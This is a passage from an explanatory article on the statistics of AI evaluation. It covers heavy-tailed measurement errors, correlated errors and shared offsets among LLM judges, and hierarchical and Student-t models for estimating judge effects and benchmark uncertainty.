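If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and Gaussian, 95% of these differences should be below 1.96. Quantities with many measurements produce far more pairs, so Bailey weighted the pairs to give every measurement equal influence. Bailey tried many curves, and Student-t distributions fitted by far the best.

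| Field | Measurements | Fitted ν | Fitted scale | 95% limit of z | Share of z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5,580 | 3.30 | 1.18 | 3.5 | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 2.75 | 1.05 | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 3.3% |
| Between laboratories | 14,097 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 9.0 | 12% |
| Gaussian with correct uncertainties | | ∞ | 1 | 1.96 | 0.00006% |

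This is the strongest evidence that Gaussian ranges are too narrow. The actual 95% limits are between 1.8 and 4.6 times as wide as a Gaussian model predicts. Old or careless work does not explain the result, because most of the interlaboratory data were recent, and dropping measurements made before 2000 left most of the tails just as heavy.

However, the spread in this study comes from the uncertainties that researchers reported, whereas a Gaussian fit uses the variance of the actual errors. The fitted curve for medicine has a standard deviation of 1.88, so a Gaussian with the same variance would have a 95% limit of 3.7, slightly wider than the observed 3.5. For particle physics, the limit would be 3.9, against an observed 3.7. The fitted curves for nuclear physics and the interlaboratory studies have infinite variance, so they don't allow this comparison. Bailey's results are therefore a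 warning about benchmark intervals that reflect only the number of answers, which resemble a laboratory's stated uncertainty with an unknown systematic error left out.

Some of the causes were plain mistakes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. A subtler cause, a faulty assumption about one piece of equipment, put a German team's measurement of the gravitational constant 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted value and took eight years to find.

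Bailey also suggests why the result should look like a Student-t. Researchers repeat a measurement under different conditions and look for a fault if the results disagree too much. This catches most large errors but lets smaller ones through. If possible systematic errors follow a power law with exponent α, and the researchers make N independent checks, the errors that survive are close to a Student-t with

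ν = N − 1 + α.

A low ν then means that few of the checks were independent. By analogy, an AI lab that runs one judge ten times with the same rubric has made very few independent checks.

Close cooperation between laboratories can make the tails much lighter. Results from six leading national laboratories had a ν of about 10 for physical standards such as mass and length, but only about 2 for chemical analyses. Bailey warns that laboratories that share a method may agree and still all be wrong, so their agreement sets only a lower limit on how heavy the tails are.

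### One AI model, several evaluators

Repeating Bailey's analysis for AI would require many cases where at least five parties had scored the same model on the same benchmark and stated their uncertainties. No such analysis seems to exist, and there is little data for one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

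This large disagreement does not measure judge offsets, because the organisations may have used different prompts or settings. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects such results in a common format, traces one difference between published scores to the software that ran the test.

Developers' reports add little independent evidence. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on openly available models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, some or all of the scores for competing models came from other reports, so one party's offset can reappear in several publications and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

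### Judges that are wrong on the same answers

The five-judge calculation assumed independent judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However large k becomes, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was taken to be the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the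 time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

More capable judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two responses. Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two kinds of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The provider made little difference, since judges from different providers were about as correlated as three models from Google.

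Adding weaker models to a panel can increase its independence without improving its verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding copies of the same model to a panel adds very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of identical Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within a panel, and going from one small Qwen judge to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

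Counting every vote as a separate observation can therefore make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons with ten judges and 100 pairs of responses. On one set of questions, the difference was significant in 79% of simulations under a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% under a test with one observation per pair. On two other sets, the tests almost always agreed.

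These correlations concern errors on individual answers. They do not measure a shared offset, because a correlation ignores each judge's average error. Two judges could make closely matching errors that cancel over the whole benchmark, or unrelated errors that are both ten points too generous on average. Grading more answers reduces the effect of errors that cancel, but it does not remove a shared average error. Evidence for a shared average error has to come from whether the judges' offsets are in the same direction.

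### Offsets in the same direction

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides evidence of both kinds. It compares three language-model judges with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation. All five applied the same written criteria to material from seven benchmarks with human grades.

One decision model, Jev, and all three language models graded lower on average than the human raters in six of the seven data sets with more than two grades. If each judge were equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others, all four would grade too low on a given data set one time in 16. The gap was largest for essays by English learners, where the human raters put 36% of the grades in the top two of five levels, but Jev and the language models each put at most about 4% there. The second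 decision model, Perplexity's Decider, graded lower on average than the human raters in only four of the seven data sets.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. In that case, the offset comes from the rubric, and any judge that reads the same rubric may share it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the errors and have not tested it.

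The judges also often made the same mistakes on individual answers. On Jev's 84 most confident wrong grades, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 answers with several raters where Jev made a confident error.

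Even the choice of reference grade can create an offset. On the essays, nearly half of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider's offset was −0.46 levels when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these averages up, −0.23 when they left them unrounded and almost zero when they rounded them down.

Judges may also share a preference for certain authors. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models favoured their own answers or preferred machine-written text to human writing. If all judges on a panel prefer machine-written text, adding more judges with the same preference will not make a comparison between an AI model and human experts fairer.

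*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) gives weaker evidence about shared errors. In this study, 16 language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and agreed with one another more than with expert raters. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which several models were unanimous, they often matched the pupils' learning gains less well.

Hardy and Kim then divided the variation in squared error among its possible sources. The choice of model accounted for about 7%, the prompt for 2% and the combination of the two for another 2%. They conclude that changing the model or prompt would not reliably fix the problem. But the largest identifiable shares, 19% and 14%, came from how particular models rated particular transcripts, so much of the squared error was not common to all models. The shared part was larger when the calculation kept the direction of the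 errors. They standardized the ratings first, which removes average leniency, so their figures cannot show how large a shared offset is.

### Hierarchical models of judges and questions

A hierarchical model estimates the offsets of individual judges and the spread of offsets among judges at the same time. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, describe one in which each grader's effect comes from a Gaussian distribution:

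grader effect ~ Normal(average for that type of grader, variance for that type).

Human graders and language-model graders each have their own average and variance. The statistical model adds the grader's effect to the effect of the AI system that wrote the answer, and cut-off points turn the total into a grade from 1 to 10. This keeps grades within the scale and allows unequal steps between them. The examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large real graders' effects are.

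The main benefit is partial pooling, which combines a judge's own record with that of similar judges. In the simplest case, the weight on the judge's own average error is

τ² / (τ² + s²/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the individual part of its errors. Suppose the average offset of similar judges is 0, τ² is 5 and s is 10 points. A judge whose errors average +6 over 20 answers gets a weight of 5/(5 + 100/20) = 0.5, so its estimated offset is +3. With 200 answers, the weight is 0.91 and the estimate is +5.5.

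The same model can include interactions, such as a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists this preference among known biases. The model can also show whether graders disagree because some are consistently harsher or because their grades are noisy. But with only three or four judges, the estimated spread between them depends heavily on the prior.

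Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a related model to real grades. Fifteen people had given 6,312 sets of ratings to news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models. The model treats the log-odds of one grade rather than the next lower one as

quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that grade.

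A T5 model had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the scores were adjusted for differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both the T5 model and the human-written reference summaries. This adjustment works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one rater grades only model A and another grades only model B, the data can't be used to distinguish a harsh rater from a poor model.

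Other hierarchical models describe the questions but not the judges. NIST's *New Report* (2026) presents results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has wider intervals, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on all similar questions. A hierarchical model of question difficulty gave narrower intervals for the second accuracy than the simple average did, but it required more assumptions. Like Miller, NIST separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two reasoning tasks, the models averaged about 83%, but they were more consistent on individual questions about data tables than on questions about logical fallacies.

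Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, add variation from run to run. They start from a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on the AI system's ability and the task's difficulty, and let that chance itself vary. A parameter κ controls how much. In the usual form of this model, the variance of the number of successes in m runs is larger than under independent runs by a factor of

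1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1).

With κ = 9 and ten runs, the factor is 1.9. Its formula has the same form as the one for correlated judges, with 1/(κ + 1) as the correlation. Including the extra variation clearly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents. The systems' ranking hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but Buran and Čadek found that standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

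This extra uncertainty does not include a judge's offset, which would appear as better answers or easier questions in the models of NIST and of Buran and Čadek.

### Student-t judge effects

An analyst can replace the Gaussian distribution of judge effects with a Student-t, so that one extreme judge has less influence on the estimates for the rest. Suppose the fifth judge in the earlier example had an offset of +13 instead of +3:

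| | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the offsets | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| 95% range for a new judge, fitted values taken as exact | −10.4 to +14.4 | −8.7 to +8.3 |

As with single grader errors, the Student-t range is narrower than the Gaussian range when the sample contains an outlier. It excludes the judge at +13, although one judge in five had an offset that large. With the original offsets, the Student-t range was wider, at ±5.3 compared with ±4.4 for the Gaussian.

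The choice of distribution also affects the estimates for individual judges. Under a Gaussian, one extreme judge raises the estimated spread across all judges, so the model pulls the others less towards the centre of the group. Under a Student-t, the estimated spread among ordinary judges stays small, so the model pulls their estimates more strongly towards the centre and leaves the extreme judge's estimate close to that judge's own data.

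Bailey argues that the scientific record supports Student-t distributions in Bayesian analyses, and a ν of about 2 to 4 would be consistent with most of that record. It is unknown whether AI judges resemble laboratories in this respect. Even with ν fixed at 3, a scale estimated from five judges is very uncertain. For the original offsets, an approximate 95% interval for the scale is 0.7 to 4.0 points, so the range for a new judge could be anywhere from ±2.2 to ±12.8 points. A few more independent judges would reduce this uncertainty more than a better choice of ν.

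Neither a Gaussian nor a Student-t can reveal a bias that all the judges share. Suppose five judges give a model average scores of 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63, and there are no reference grades. These scores have the same spread as the original offsets, so the 95% interval for their average is 60 ± 2.78. The scores would be the same if the true score were 50 and all five judges were ten points more generous than they appear. A Student-t fitted to these scores is also centred at 60. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's formula has the same limitation, because adding one unit to every summary's quality and to every rater's severity leaves all the predicted grades unchanged.

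Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. Without reference grades, even unlimited answers and additional judges are generally not enough to recover the models' true scores. Pass/fail grades can still rank the models correctly if the judges make errors at the same rates for every model and pass good answers more often than bad ones. With three or more possible grades, even the ranking can be undetermined under similar conditions.

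An analyst can include the common bias in the range by giving it a wide prior. If the analyst believes that this bias has a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average score in the five-judge example rises from 1 to √(1 + 9) = 3.2 points. Adding judges can reduce the 1 under the square root but not the 9, which comes entirely from the analyst's judgment until someone compares the judges with reference grades.
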